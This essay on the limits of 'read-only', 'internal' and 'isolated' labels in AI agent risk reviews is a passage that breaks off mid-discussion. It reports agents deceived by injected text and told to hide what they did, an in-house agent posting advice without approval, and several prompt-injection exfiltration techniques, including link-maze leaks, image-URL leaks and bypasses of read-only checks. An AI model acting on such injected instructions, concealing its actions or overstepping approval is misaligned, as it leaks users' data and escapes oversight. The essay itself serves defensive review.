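# Permission categories such as "read-only" and "internal" in risk reviews of AI agents

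## What permission categories are and how agent reviews use them

A permission category is a short label for the kind of access that a software tool, a credential or a whole deployment has. Common examples are "read-only", "internal" and "sandboxed". Organisations that deploy AI agents often use these labels to decide how closely to review an agent. For example, a firm might approve an agent that can only read with little scrutiny, but examine one that can send payments in detail. Some sorting is unavoidable because nobody can examine everything with equal care, but whether these labels are a sound way to sort depends on what they guarantee.

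### Agents, tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching mail, fetching a web page or running code. Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents* gives the example of an agent asked to fix a failing test. It first calls search and file-reading tools to find the test and the surrounding code. The output of each call is added to the text the model reads to decide what to do next.

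Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP as the industry standard and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its development kits. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application in which the agent runs. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input specification, sometimes with a few extra fields about how the tool behaves. The model then chooses which tool to call and when. In the current specification, the chapter *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

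Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that the tool presents to another system to show whose authority it is using. The credential's scope is what the system will let the holder do. A mail token's scope might include reading messages but not sending them, in which case the mail service refuses any request to send that uses the token. MCP servers can also use scopes to list only the tools that the caller's credential permits.

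Prompt injection exploits the fact that instructions and data both reach the model as text. An attacker places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a line telling any AI system to look up the reader's recent invoices first. The model receives that line in a tool result, reads it alongside the employee's request, and may act on it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in a March 2026 blog post that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. A reviewer therefore has to consider that the agent may be following instructions from someone who does not work for the firm.

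An organisation carries out a deployment review before it lets an agent operate, and again at intervals afterwards. In a full review, the reviewer lists the agent's tools and credentials, works out what could go wrong with them, and sets conditions on the agent's use. A reviewer with forty requests in the queue can use permission categories to choose which ones to read closely.

### Declared and enforced labels

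A permission label such as "read-only" can be either declared or enforced. A declared label is someone's description of a tool, such as a field the supplier fills in or an entry a project team writes on a form. An enforced label is a limit imposed by a mechanism outside the agent, such as a mail service that blocks the agent from sending. A tool wrongly declared read-only can still write, but if the limit is enforced, the agent's attempt to write fails.

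Even when a permission label is enforced, a reviewer still has to find out which mechanism enforces it and which kinds of access it covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. But a rule that forbids reading a file of secrets covers only the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the program recognises, such as `cat`. A Python script that opens the file itself is not blocked. To block this, a user has to turn on the sandbox, in which the operating system restricts shell commands and any process they start.

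Some limits that look enforced can be bypassed. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, runs some terminal commands automatically and requires approval for others. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this sorting is "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because an obfuscated command can evade detection.

### The four MCP hints

MCP has a standard vocabulary for declared labels. A supplier can describe a tool's behaviour with optional fields called tool annotations. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, each true or false. The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema, published in November 2025, defines them as follows.

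| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if the supplier leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, where false means it only adds | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

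The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them must assume that a tool without annotations writes data, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers ship without annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers report, and clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that are not read-only, so once a supplier sets `readOnlyHint` to true, `openWorldHint` is the only other risk hint that still carries information. Suppliers disagree about what that hint means. In the schema, it covers any interaction with outside entities. OpenAI's *Define tools* tells suppliers to set it when a tool can *affect* public or external systems, which arguably excludes a tool that only retrieves a page. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, documentation from a sales-software company, marks all the company's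 tools as open-world because they reach the company's own servers. The maintainers acknowledge the ambiguity and note that "external" might mean outside the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine.

All four are hints, and a supplier can set them falsely. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The compromise was that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. Most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions, according to the same blog post, so the rule has little effect after installation. The maintainers say that annotations enforce nothing, and OpenAI likewise tells suppliers that they do not replace authorisation checks on the server. Proposals for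 richer annotations were open in 2026, but these four are the ones that clients read.

### How labels decide what people look at

The maintainers suggest that a client might skip the confirmation dialog when a tool is marked `readOnlyHint: true`. Suppliers have adopted this idea. Outreach, for example, describes a read-only tool as "safe to auto-approve" and says that most MCP clients run such calls without involving the user. These tools are also all marked open-world, which the maintainers suggest should make a client check the output for untrusted content. Outreach omits the open-world hint when it explains how annotations change client behaviour.

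Other products' settings also treat read-only actions as safe. Salesforce's coding agent has three modes, and *Permissions and Safety* recommends starting with "Run safe defaults", which approves read-only actions automatically. ChatGPT's developer mode lets users connect their own MCP servers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it counts any tool without the `readOnlyHint` annotation as a write action, and write actions need confirmation by default. In Claude Code, file reads need no approval, and a built-in list of commands that includes `cat`, `grep` and `find` runs without a prompt in every mode.

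Products differ in how they handle a conflict between a read-only label and another signal. Claude Code users can add a rule that forces a prompt for read-only commands. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, according to Microsoft, the software can approve a read-only command before it checks the user's approval rules, so the command runs without a prompt even if the user has written a rule requiring one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that in Codex, the company's coding agent, a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only hint.

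In other products, the label has less effect on whether a call needs approval. Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* tells suppliers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval. The older software that used the hint to set default confirmations is due for removal in February 2027. ChatGPT has also asked for confirmation of read-only calls at times. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained of repeatedly having to approve "harmless read-only queries". A reply in another thread, *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, explained that a model decides when to ask based on the context of the conversation, and that read-only calls are not automatically exempt because a read tool can still leak data to a server.

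There is good evidence that the people who build clients treat "read-only" as a reason to look less, with exceptions. But a confirmation prompt reviews only a single call, and product documentation describes defaults. Showing how a firm's security team behaves when it reads the same word on a form would require evidence about people. Usage data doesn't help much so far either. The closest thing in production to choosing tools by their annotations is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. That is a fair number of people choosing the category when it is offered as a switch, but the figure doesn't measure whether they then watch the agent less.

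The assumption has found its way into safety research as well. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, start from least privilege, the principle that a component should hold only the authority its current task requires. They propose to hide dangerous tools from an agent until the task needs them and the right authorisation is in place. In their model each tool has a risk level ρ, which is low, medium or high, and a set α of authorisation facts, such as "recipient confirmed". Write *s* for the set of facts established so far. A tool that the agent could use for its next step towards the goal becomes visible if

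ρ = low, or α ⊆ *s*.

Read-only tools get ρ = low and α = ∅, the empty set. They therefore pass both checks, since the empty set is a subset of every set. They also add nothing to the paper's weighted measure of attack surface, which counts each visible low-risk tool as 0, each medium-risk tool as 1 and each high-risk tool as 4.

Iyer and Babu's method works against the dangers it targets. They built a synthetic benchmark with 100 tools and ran it with a worst-case agent that obeys an injected instruction whenever the tool it names is visible. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible, 25% succeeded under an earlier filter that ignored risk, and none succeeded under the new method. Seven commercially hosted models showed the same fall from 25% to zero. But every attack targeted a tool for sending, sharing or deleting, so the experiment could not have detected misuse of a read-only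 tool. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not prevent injections that manipulate low-risk tools, and that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. They also describe the risk tiers as the unit that a reviewer audits. A reviewer who followed that description would spend time on borderline cases such as `create_draft`, which their two annotators disagreed about, and none on a mail search.

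### The staff assistant

For example, a firm wants to pilot a staff assistant, an agent with three tools. `search_mail` reads the mailbox of the employee using the assistant, `read_wiki` reads the company wiki, and `fetch_page` retrieves any web page. An employee might ask what a customer complained about last month, whether the wiki has a policy on it, and what the customer's website says about the product. None of the tools sends, edits or deletes anything, and all three have `readOnlyHint` set to true. The project team labels the pilot internal because only employees will use it.

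A review based on permission categories takes minutes. The reviewer checks whether the agent has tools that can write data or users outside the firm, finds neither, and approves the pilot as low risk.

This firm runs its own servers, has good reason to trust them, and has set the hints correctly. The rule about untrusted servers therefore does not help, because it protects a client against a supplier who declares a tool read-only and lets it delete files. The formal model would not have stopped the pilot either, because the staff assistant's attack surface is zero if all three tools count as read-only. (A strict annotator might not count `fetch_page` as read-only, since Iyer and Babu's rubric also covers whether outsiders can observe an action, and whoever runs a website can see the requests that reach it.) The reviewer has not asked what the mailbox contains, who can write the pages that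 the agent will read, or what the three tools allow together. Categorical reassurance is treating a deployment as low risk because of its label, without examining what it can do.

The argument that this is a mistake, and one worth the trouble of correcting, has four premises:

1. The labels do not bound the harm. A deployment can deserve every label it has and still do serious damage.
2. The labels lower scrutiny. People who see "read-only" or "internal" look less hard than they otherwise would.
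3. An analysis of capability and composition finds what the labels miss. A capability is an effect the agent can bring about with its tools, its credentials and the model's skill. Composition is the joining of tools, credentials, data sources or agents in one deployment, together with the effects that only the combination allows.
4. That analysis is affordable for an organisation with many agents to review and few people to review them.

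The claim that permission labels sometimes fail to limit harm and the claim that they lower scrutiny can be true or false independently. The first is about engineering, and a single well-documented incident is enough to show that it is true. The second is about human behaviour. If it is false, a label that understates the risk does little damage, because reviewers look beyond it anyway. Someone could accept both claims and still review by label because reviewers don't have time for anything better. Answering that objection requires evidence that a fuller analysis finds real problems with a manageable amount of work.

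## What "read-only" promises and what it leaves out

A read-only tool is one whose named operation is not meant to change the named resource. A mail search, for example, is not meant to change the mailbox. The definition covers only that operation and that resource, so it leaves out what the agent does next with the result and any effects elsewhere, such as on the server that receives the request. It also describes what the operation is meant to do, which can differ from what the software does.

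The web has long had a similar definition. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, has several request methods, such as GET for retrieving a page, POST for submitting data and DELETE for removing something. The current standard, RFC 9110 (2022), classes GET and three other methods as "safe", meaning that the client does not request or expect any change on the server. A safe request can still have side effects, even harmful ones, but the client did not ask for them and is not accountable for them. In one of the standard's examples, a server logs every request, as most do, and this counts as safe even if the log fills the disk and the server fails. In the other, clicking on an advertisement sends a safe request, although the click often costs the advertiser money.

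"Safe" in HTTP is therefore largely a rule about who is responsible for an effect. It exists so that operators can let search-engine crawlers follow links without fear of causing damage. If opening a link deletes a page, the site's owner is at fault. Under the standard, browsers should also warn users before an unsafe action, much as MCP clients ask for confirmation of writes. But a crawler follows links for its operator's purposes, while an agent may choose a request because an attacker's text directed it to. In that case, holding the site's owner responsible does little to help the firm using the agent.

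*The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, applies the same idea to database-style searches. A query is safe with respect to the resource it names, although the server may create other resources while answering it. MCP's `readOnlyHint` is nominally broader, since it means that the tool does not modify its "environment", but the schema does not define where the environment ends. On a strict reading, no web tool would qualify, because every fetch adds an entry to a server log. Suppliers who label a fetch tool read-only must mean something closer to HTTP's definition.

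### Disclosure can be the whole harm

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which is about who can alter data, from confidentiality, which is about who can see it. "Read-only" is a claim about integrity. With a payroll table or a mailbox, the main danger is often that the wrong person reads it, which a read-only restriction does not prevent.

A reviewer also can't tell from a read-only label how much the holder can read. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, administrators can assign hundreds of ready-made roles. The general Reader role permits every action whose name ends in `/read`. Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) identified ten roles with narrower-sounding names that include the same blanket permission. Microsoft described Managed Applications Reader, for instance, as a role for reading the resources in a managed application, but it let the holder read every resource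 in its scope. Such a role exposes the source code and environment variables of scripts and web applications, which often contain passwords. It also reveals who holds which permissions and what activity the organisation logs, which would help an intruder plan an attack.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and changed the documentation instead of the roles. That decision is partly defensible, because Azure requires separate permissions for stored files and the contents of its secrets vault. Still, an administrator who assigned one of these roles because of its name would have granted far more access than intended, even though none of the extra access was write access.

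The same gap appears in products built for agents. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, by the database hosting company Supabase, says most people's biggest worry is that a language model will delete or modify their data. Supabase introduced a read-only mode in response, but it describes the real threat as prompt injection, which can make the model reveal information it shouldn't. Blocking write queries doesn't prevent this, because the model can still read everything it could before.

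### A read request carries information out

An agent must send a request to retrieve a page, and the address in that request can contain information. The HTTP standard warns that an address built from user-provided data may reveal something sensitive. The standard also gives access logging as its example of a harmless side effect, but whoever runs the server can find the address in that log.

Anthropic designed `web_fetch`, the tool that Claude uses to open web pages, with this problem in mind. Claude's chat product can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, so an attacker might try to make Claude add those facts to an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that, to prevent this, the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that a companion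 search tool had returned. Software enforced the rule, so it would hold even if an attacker persuaded the model to try opening a different address.

Ayush Paul found one exception and published it in July 2026. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a fake coffee-shop website that showed Claude a different page from the one other visitors saw. Claude's page imitated a security check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from abuse, and told AI assistants to identify their user by following a link for each letter. Each link led to another page of links. Claude only chose among addresses that Paul had supplied, and the sequence of choices spelled out the user's name, employer and home town. The blogger dyb writes in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude the town, and that Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon.

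It is possible to calculate how much information can escape this way. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits, so *k* choices convey

*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

Paul's pages each had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch conveyed at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the attack took roughly 30 fetches, which comes to at most about 143 bits. The actual amount is lower because the letters in a name are partly predictable, but 30 fetches are enough for a name, an employer and a town.

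The number of links affects only the speed:

| Links on each page | Bits per fetch | Fetches to send the same 143 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 143 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 30 |
| 37 | 5.21 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 15 |

Even two links per page would have been enough to leak the data, given time. Limiting an agent to existing links slows a leak, which makes a large database harder to steal but does little to protect a password.

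Tencent's security lab tried the method on a more valuable target, an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. In the test, reported in *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026), the agent's memory held the key, and the pages had 37 links, one for each letter, each digit and a hyphen. The server log captured about one character every one or two seconds, so a 40-character key would take about a minute. Tencent had deliberately made the agent easy to fool by giving it standing instructions to follow requests on web pages. The test is therefore good evidence that the channel can carry a key, but weak evidence of how often a better-defended agent would comply.

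Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability by stopping `web_fetch` from following links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer click through a website by itself. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying that it had already found the problem internally. The fix closes only this channel. dyb points out that an outside observer could in principle learn something from any choice an agent makes, including the timing and order of its requests, but does not show that using either would be practical against Claude.

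The staff assistant has weaker protection than Claude had before the fix. Its `fetch_page` tool retrieves any web page, so an attacker would not need a maze of links. A web address can hold thousands of characters, so a single request could carry most of an email. The danger comes from combining this tool with a private mailbox and pages that outsiders write.

### An operation classed as a read may run something

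Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, called nodes. A program on each node, the kubelet, starts software in isolated containers. Monitoring tools need permission to request performance figures from the kubelet, and many have `get` permission on a resource called `nodes/proxy`. In Kubernetes permissions, `get` normally means reading, while running a command in a container normally requires `create`. An administrator who saw that a monitoring tool had only `get` permission would reasonably conclude it was read-only.

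In January 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton showed that this permission was enough to run commands in any container on any node that its holder could reach over the network. Two design flaws combined to allow this:

- The kubelet chooses which permission to check from the HTTP method of the request. It treats a GET request as `get` and a POST request as `create`. Commands can also travel over WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, and every WebSocket connection opens with a GET request. The kubelet therefore sees a read, confirms that the holder may read, and opens the connection without checking again.
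- The functions that run commands have no permission of their own. They fall under `nodes/proxy`, the same catch-all that covered most other requests to the kubelet.

When Helton sent the same kind of command by POST, the kubelet rejected it. The label was therefore enforced, but enforcement depended only on how the request arrived, not on what it would do. When someone connects directly to the kubelet, the Kubernetes audit log shows that a permission check took place but not which command ran.

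Helton found 69 Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes) that mention the permission. Some use it only if an administrator turns on a particular option, so the number of vulnerable installations is unknown.

The Kubernetes security team replied that the behaviour was "working as intended". It accepted that the permission was risky but argued that a second check would be brittle and might miss cases. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so they would no longer need `nodes/proxy`. The Kubernetes maintainers finalised those permissions in version 1.36, in April 2026. A tool with `get` on `nodes/metrics`, for example, can now read performance figures without being able to run anything.

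Helton called the plan a step in the right direction but objected that it left the underlying flaw in place. Kubernetes had fixed the same mistake in another component in version 1.35 by adding a second check, which makes the team's argument against adding one here harder to accept. The kubelet also still accepts the old permission so that existing installations keep working. Upgrading therefore protects only administrators who also move their tools to the new permissions and remove the old one.

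In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI systems. Anyone with its read-only Viewer role could click a link in the web console and get a command line with full control of the main machine in a certain type of computing cluster. From there, they could obtain a token with write access to the project's storage and databases. Google said this was working as intended but passed the report to its product team.

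Supposedly read-only database connectors have failed too. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found a way to bypass the read-only restriction in Anthropic's example connector for Postgres, a widely used database, and run any database statement. *MCP Servers for SQL*, from the database-tools company Draxlr, explains that the connector put each query inside a read-only transaction but never checked whether the query contained more than one statement. One statement could end the transaction, and the next would then run without the restriction. Anthropic had deprecated the connector in July 2025, but people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week when Datadog published its findings that August.

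Amazon's cloud division found a more serious flaw in its own Postgres connector. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could bypass the connector's read-only check by placing a crafted statement in content the connector would process. On a customer-managed database server, the statement might then run operating-system commands. Version 1.1.7 fixed the problem. Draxlr also reports that Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent penetration tester, found ways around the read-only limit in 14 database connectors in July 2026. If that count is right, a reviewer should not take a connector's read-only setting as proof that the agent can't write.

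`fetch_page` has a version of this problem even if its own code is correct. Some websites ignore the HTTP rule and make changes in response to GET requests, and the standard warns of "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs open every link on such a site. For example, an email might contain a link that approves an expense claim when opened. If the staff assistant finds that link with `search_mail` and opens it with `fetch_page`, it approves the claim using two read-only tools.

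### What the agent reads can steer its next action

A permission label describes one operation at a time, but an agent chooses each operation after reading the result of the previous one. In Paul's attack, opening one web page led Claude to open about 30 more. All were reads, so a client that approves reads automatically would have approved the whole sequence.

What an agent reads can lead it to write if it also has a tool that can write. *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on the AI security blog Embrace The Red, describes an image made to look like a puzzle. The puzzle's solution was a false fact about the user, and faint text in the image was meant to steer Claude towards its memory tool. Analysing an image changes nothing by itself, but it could lead Claude to save a false memory, which could then influence later conversations.

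An agent with no write tools can still affect what people do, because they can act on its answers. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant for a supplier's bank details, and the assistant reads a page where an attacker has planted a false account number. The assistant repeats the number and the employee pays the attacker, even though every tool call was read-only.

The agent's answer can also hide what happened. The page in Tencent's test contained an instruction not to mention the supposed verification to the user. The agent only partly complied, reporting that the site appeared to be a security verification system. According to Tencent, the user still didn't know that any data had been sent out. A firm that relies on employees to notice when a read-only agent misbehaves is therefore relying on a summary that the attacker may have influenced.

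### What the agent reads may be a credential

Entra ID is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's user accounts. Someone with its Global Reader role can see everything the most powerful administrator can see but can't change anything, so organisations give the role to auditors, compliance software and outside security contractors.

In *Read-Only Is a Lie*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) created an account with this role and no other administrative access. A single GET request from the account returned a working secret that a monitoring program on a company's own servers uses to log in to Microsoft's cloud. The researchers then logged in as that program, collected two more keys, and wrote data to Microsoft's monitoring system and its storage.

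Reading the credential also stopped the monitoring, even if the reader never used it. Microsoft's service issued a new secret every time anyone asked for it, which invalidated the previous one and locked out the real monitoring program until an administrator registered it again.

An Azure convention should have prevented this. Operations that return secrets normally use POST, so read-only roles can't call them, but this one used GET and was named `credentials/read`. The service let readers in because it used its own list of approved Entra roles, not because of the blanket `/read` permission that the researchers first suspected. In their tests, it accepted an account with Global Reader and refused one with Azure's general Reader role. An administrator who reviewed Azure permissions would therefore have found nobody with access.

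All three researchers work for Cymulate, which sells security testing, and so have an interest in alarming results. But Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, rated it "Important" and reported it resolved in August 2026. Kalendarov and colleagues also report that the stolen identity did not give them access to Microsoft's other services, and that the false sign-in events they submitted never appeared in the sign-in logs.

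A year earlier, Ariel Simon of Token Security had found a similar error. Simon counted 9,618 Azure actions with names ending in `/read` and looked for one that returned a secret. One returned the shared key for a VPN gateway, which connects a company's private networks over the internet. In some configurations, anyone with the key could join those networks. Microsoft rated this flaw "Important" as well, and fixed it by requiring a separate permission to fetch the key. Someone assigning the Reader role could not reasonably check thousands of actions for such a mistake.

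Agents can find credentials in more ordinary places, such as mailboxes, which contain password-reset links and passwords that colleagues have sent each other. In a related bulletin, AWS (2026) warns against connecting an agent to Postgres through an account with full privileges, partly because such an account can read the tables where the database keeps its credentials. Once an agent has a credential, what it can do depends on what the credential permits, rather than on the label of the tool that found it.

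### What read-only does prevent

An enforced read-only limit still removes a real class of harm, because the agent can't directly alter or delete data through that connection. If the staff assistant's mail token permits only reading, an attacker who takes control of the assistant can't use it to send fraudulent invoices from the employee's account, delete messages, or set up a rule that forwards future mail to an outsider. A reviewer can rule out these serious harms for that token.

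Read-only access also blocks some of the ways data could leak. An agent with write access might copy customer records into a support ticket that an attacker can read. Without write access, it would need another way to send them out, such as a web request.

Blocked deletions rarely lead to public reports, so it is hard to measure how often this protection matters. Paul, Helton and Kalendarov's team, all researchers, demonstrated that data can leak through read-only access, but their findings do not show how often attackers do the same. Supabase says that there has been no reported incident of a customer losing data through its MCP server. That is some evidence that such leaks are uncommon, but the company has an interest in saying so, and a leak made of ordinary web requests is easy to miss.

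The protection is strongest when the system that holds the data enforces it. AWS describes a dedicated database account with minimal privileges as "the strongest control", because the database then applies the limit to every query it receives. OSV's *CVE 2025 59333*, a record of a flaw in another database connector, recommends restricting users to the specific tables they need. Unlike removing write access, that restriction also reduces what the agent can disclose.

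The value of preventing changes also depends on the data. A firm with good backups can restore a deleted mailbox but can't retrieve a copy that someone else has taken, so read-only access to a mailbox prevents only the harm that is easier to repair. A public product catalogue contains nothing secret, but a false price in it could be expensive, so enforced read-only access removes most of the risk.

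## What "internal" and "isolated" say about an agent

The project team called the staff assistant internal because only employees will use it. But the word has at least three other meanings in a risk review, and a form with a single box for "internal" doesn't show which one the team meant.

### Four meanings of "internal"

"Internal" can describe who uses a system or where it sits, such as on the firm's own network, behind a firewall that blocks most outside connections. It can also be a grade of data. Many firms sort documents into levels such as public, internal, confidential and restricted, where "internal" is a low grade for material that any employee may read. Companies that develop AI models also call it internal use when their own staff and research systems run a model, sometimes one that nobody outside the company can use.

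The staff assistant gets a different answer under each meaning:

| Meaning | Is the staff assistant internal? |
|---|---|
| Network | Only in part. The wiki is on the firm's network, but `fetch_page` contacts any website. |
| Users | Yes. Only employees can ask it questions. |
| Data | Not reliably. Most wiki pages carry the "internal" grade, but a mailbox may also hold salary letters and legal advice. |
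| A developer's use of its own model | No, unless the firm develops the model itself. |

Other systems are "internal" in one sense but not another. A customer chatbot can run on the firm's own network but accept messages from anyone. A payroll assistant with three authorised users may hold data far more sensitive than the "internal" grade covers.

Knowing that the users are employees also doesn't help a reviewer determine who wrote the text the agent reads. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox that `search_mail` searches, and anyone with a website can publish a page that `fetch_page` could retrieve. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection without being a user.

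Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this in June 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's own documents and mail. According to Fortune (2025), an attacker could trigger the attack just by sending the user an email. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, adds that the user never had to open the email and that Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

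Attackers can also use routes other than email. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Salesforce's agent that began with a public web form for sales enquiries. In another attack, by Zenity Labs, the attacker wrote to a company's support address. Many companies automatically copy such emails into the system where developers track their work, so a developer's coding agent would find the attacker's text in an internal ticket.

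### Colleagues are not one audience

Employees are entitled to see different information. Kolhe gives an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a shared chat channel, where it works with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget. The agent's software confirms that the officer may open the relevant files, and the agent posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

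Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and proposes a rule that such software could apply. The agent should retrieve only what everyone who will see the answer is entitled to read. If *A* is the set of people in the channel and *P*(*a*) is the set of documents that person *a* may read, the agent may retrieve only

⋂ *P*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *A*.

This rule would have kept the salary out of the channel. It could also make the agent much less useful, because adding a person can never enlarge the set, and one new trainee might shrink it to almost nothing. The rule depends on accurate records of who may read what. The staff assistant avoids the problem while it answers one employee from that employee's own mailbox, but it would no longer do so once someone added it to a group chat.

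An incident at Meta in March 2026 involved only Meta's staff and systems. The Information reported that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had misused any user data.

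The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson described the agent as running "within a secure development environment". That may well be true, and such an environment can limit which systems an agent touches. In this incident, however, a person who had read the agent's advice made the harmful change.

### Why security engineers stopped trusting the network

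Security engineers have already argued at length about "internal" in the network sense. Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the perimeter. A firewall inspected connections from the internet, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of systems.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains why relying on a network perimeter stopped working. Remote work, personal devices and cloud services had left organisations without a single perimeter to defend. The perimeter also did little against attackers who had already crossed it, for example by stealing an employee's password. They could then move from system to system, which security engineers call lateral movement.

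Zero trust has replaced this approach, at least in principle. Its central rule on networks is "Network location alone does not imply trust." An organisation assumes that an attacker is already inside its network, and it holds requests from that network to the same requirements as requests from anywhere else.

When a person or program requests a particular resource, such as a database, a component called the policy engine approves or denies the request. It uses the organisation's rules, information about the requester and the device, and sometimes the time of day or the requester's past behaviour. A separate enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. Permission covers only that resource and gives the least access the task needs.

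Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the terminal then counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checks closer to whatever needs protection, to keep the trusted area as small as possible.

Rose and colleagues say that perimeter defences such as firewalls still help to block attackers from the internet, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of perimeter defences and zero trust indefinitely. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, but following it is voluntary. A reviewer can therefore give a network boundary some credit without skipping the rest of the review.

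Zero trust only partly solves the problem with agents. A sentence on a web page might prompt the staff assistant to search an employee's mail. The assistant presents that employee's valid token, and the policy engine checks that the account may read the mailbox and allows the request. The engine cannot directly detect that the web page prompted the search.

Rose and colleagues note a related limit, that an attacker with the valid credentials of someone in human resources may still be able to open the employee database. They also warn that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, although they were writing about agents used to manage security.

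Even so, checking each request limits the damage. A token for one employee's mailbox won't open a colleague's, and a policy engine that uses past behaviour might block an assistant that suddenly requests hundreds of messages.

### A message to the user's own inbox

An agent's message to its own user looks purely internal. The user already has access to everything the agent can read, so the message seems to disclose nothing. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's mail, files and chats with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asked permission before it sent an email or posted a chat message. Microsoft made an exception for messages to the user, which the agent sent without asking, and users had no setting to change this.

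PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison covered in May 2026, describes how an attacker could exploit the exception. The user uploads a skill, a file of instructions for the agent, without noticing that it contains a prompt injection. The user then asks for a summary of the week's work. The injected text leads the agent to collect download links for the user's files and put them in a message to the user, inside the addresses of external images. When the user opens the message, the mail or chat program requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker. Anyone with the links can download the files.

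The exception was based on a reasonable assumption about who would read the message, but it did not account for the program that displays the message, which contacts outside servers to load images. The leak uses the same channel as a web fetch, but the user's own software sends the request after the agent has finished. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's tools would miss the leak.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the injected text took up 5 of the file's 81 lines. Five trials show that the attack is practical, but they are too few to estimate how often it would succeed against other users. PromptArmor also sells monitoring for this kind of risk, but its description of the mechanism is specific and doesn't depend on the success rate. When users schedule a task such as a weekly summary, nobody is watching while the agent writes the message.

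Administrators can reduce the risk by blocking downloads of sensitive files, but employees can then open those files only in a browser and can't print them. In a separate guide, PromptArmor says Copilot Cowork inherits "every channel of untrusted content the user touches", including email. The same is true of any assistant that works with an employee's full access.

### How "isolated" agents attacked another company

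"Isolated" and "test" are labels of the same kind. In one of OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026, two assumptions that reviewers may make from these labels were wrong: that an isolated agent has no effects outside its sandbox, and that nothing real is at stake in a test.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet, but the agents shared one internal service from which they could install software packages.

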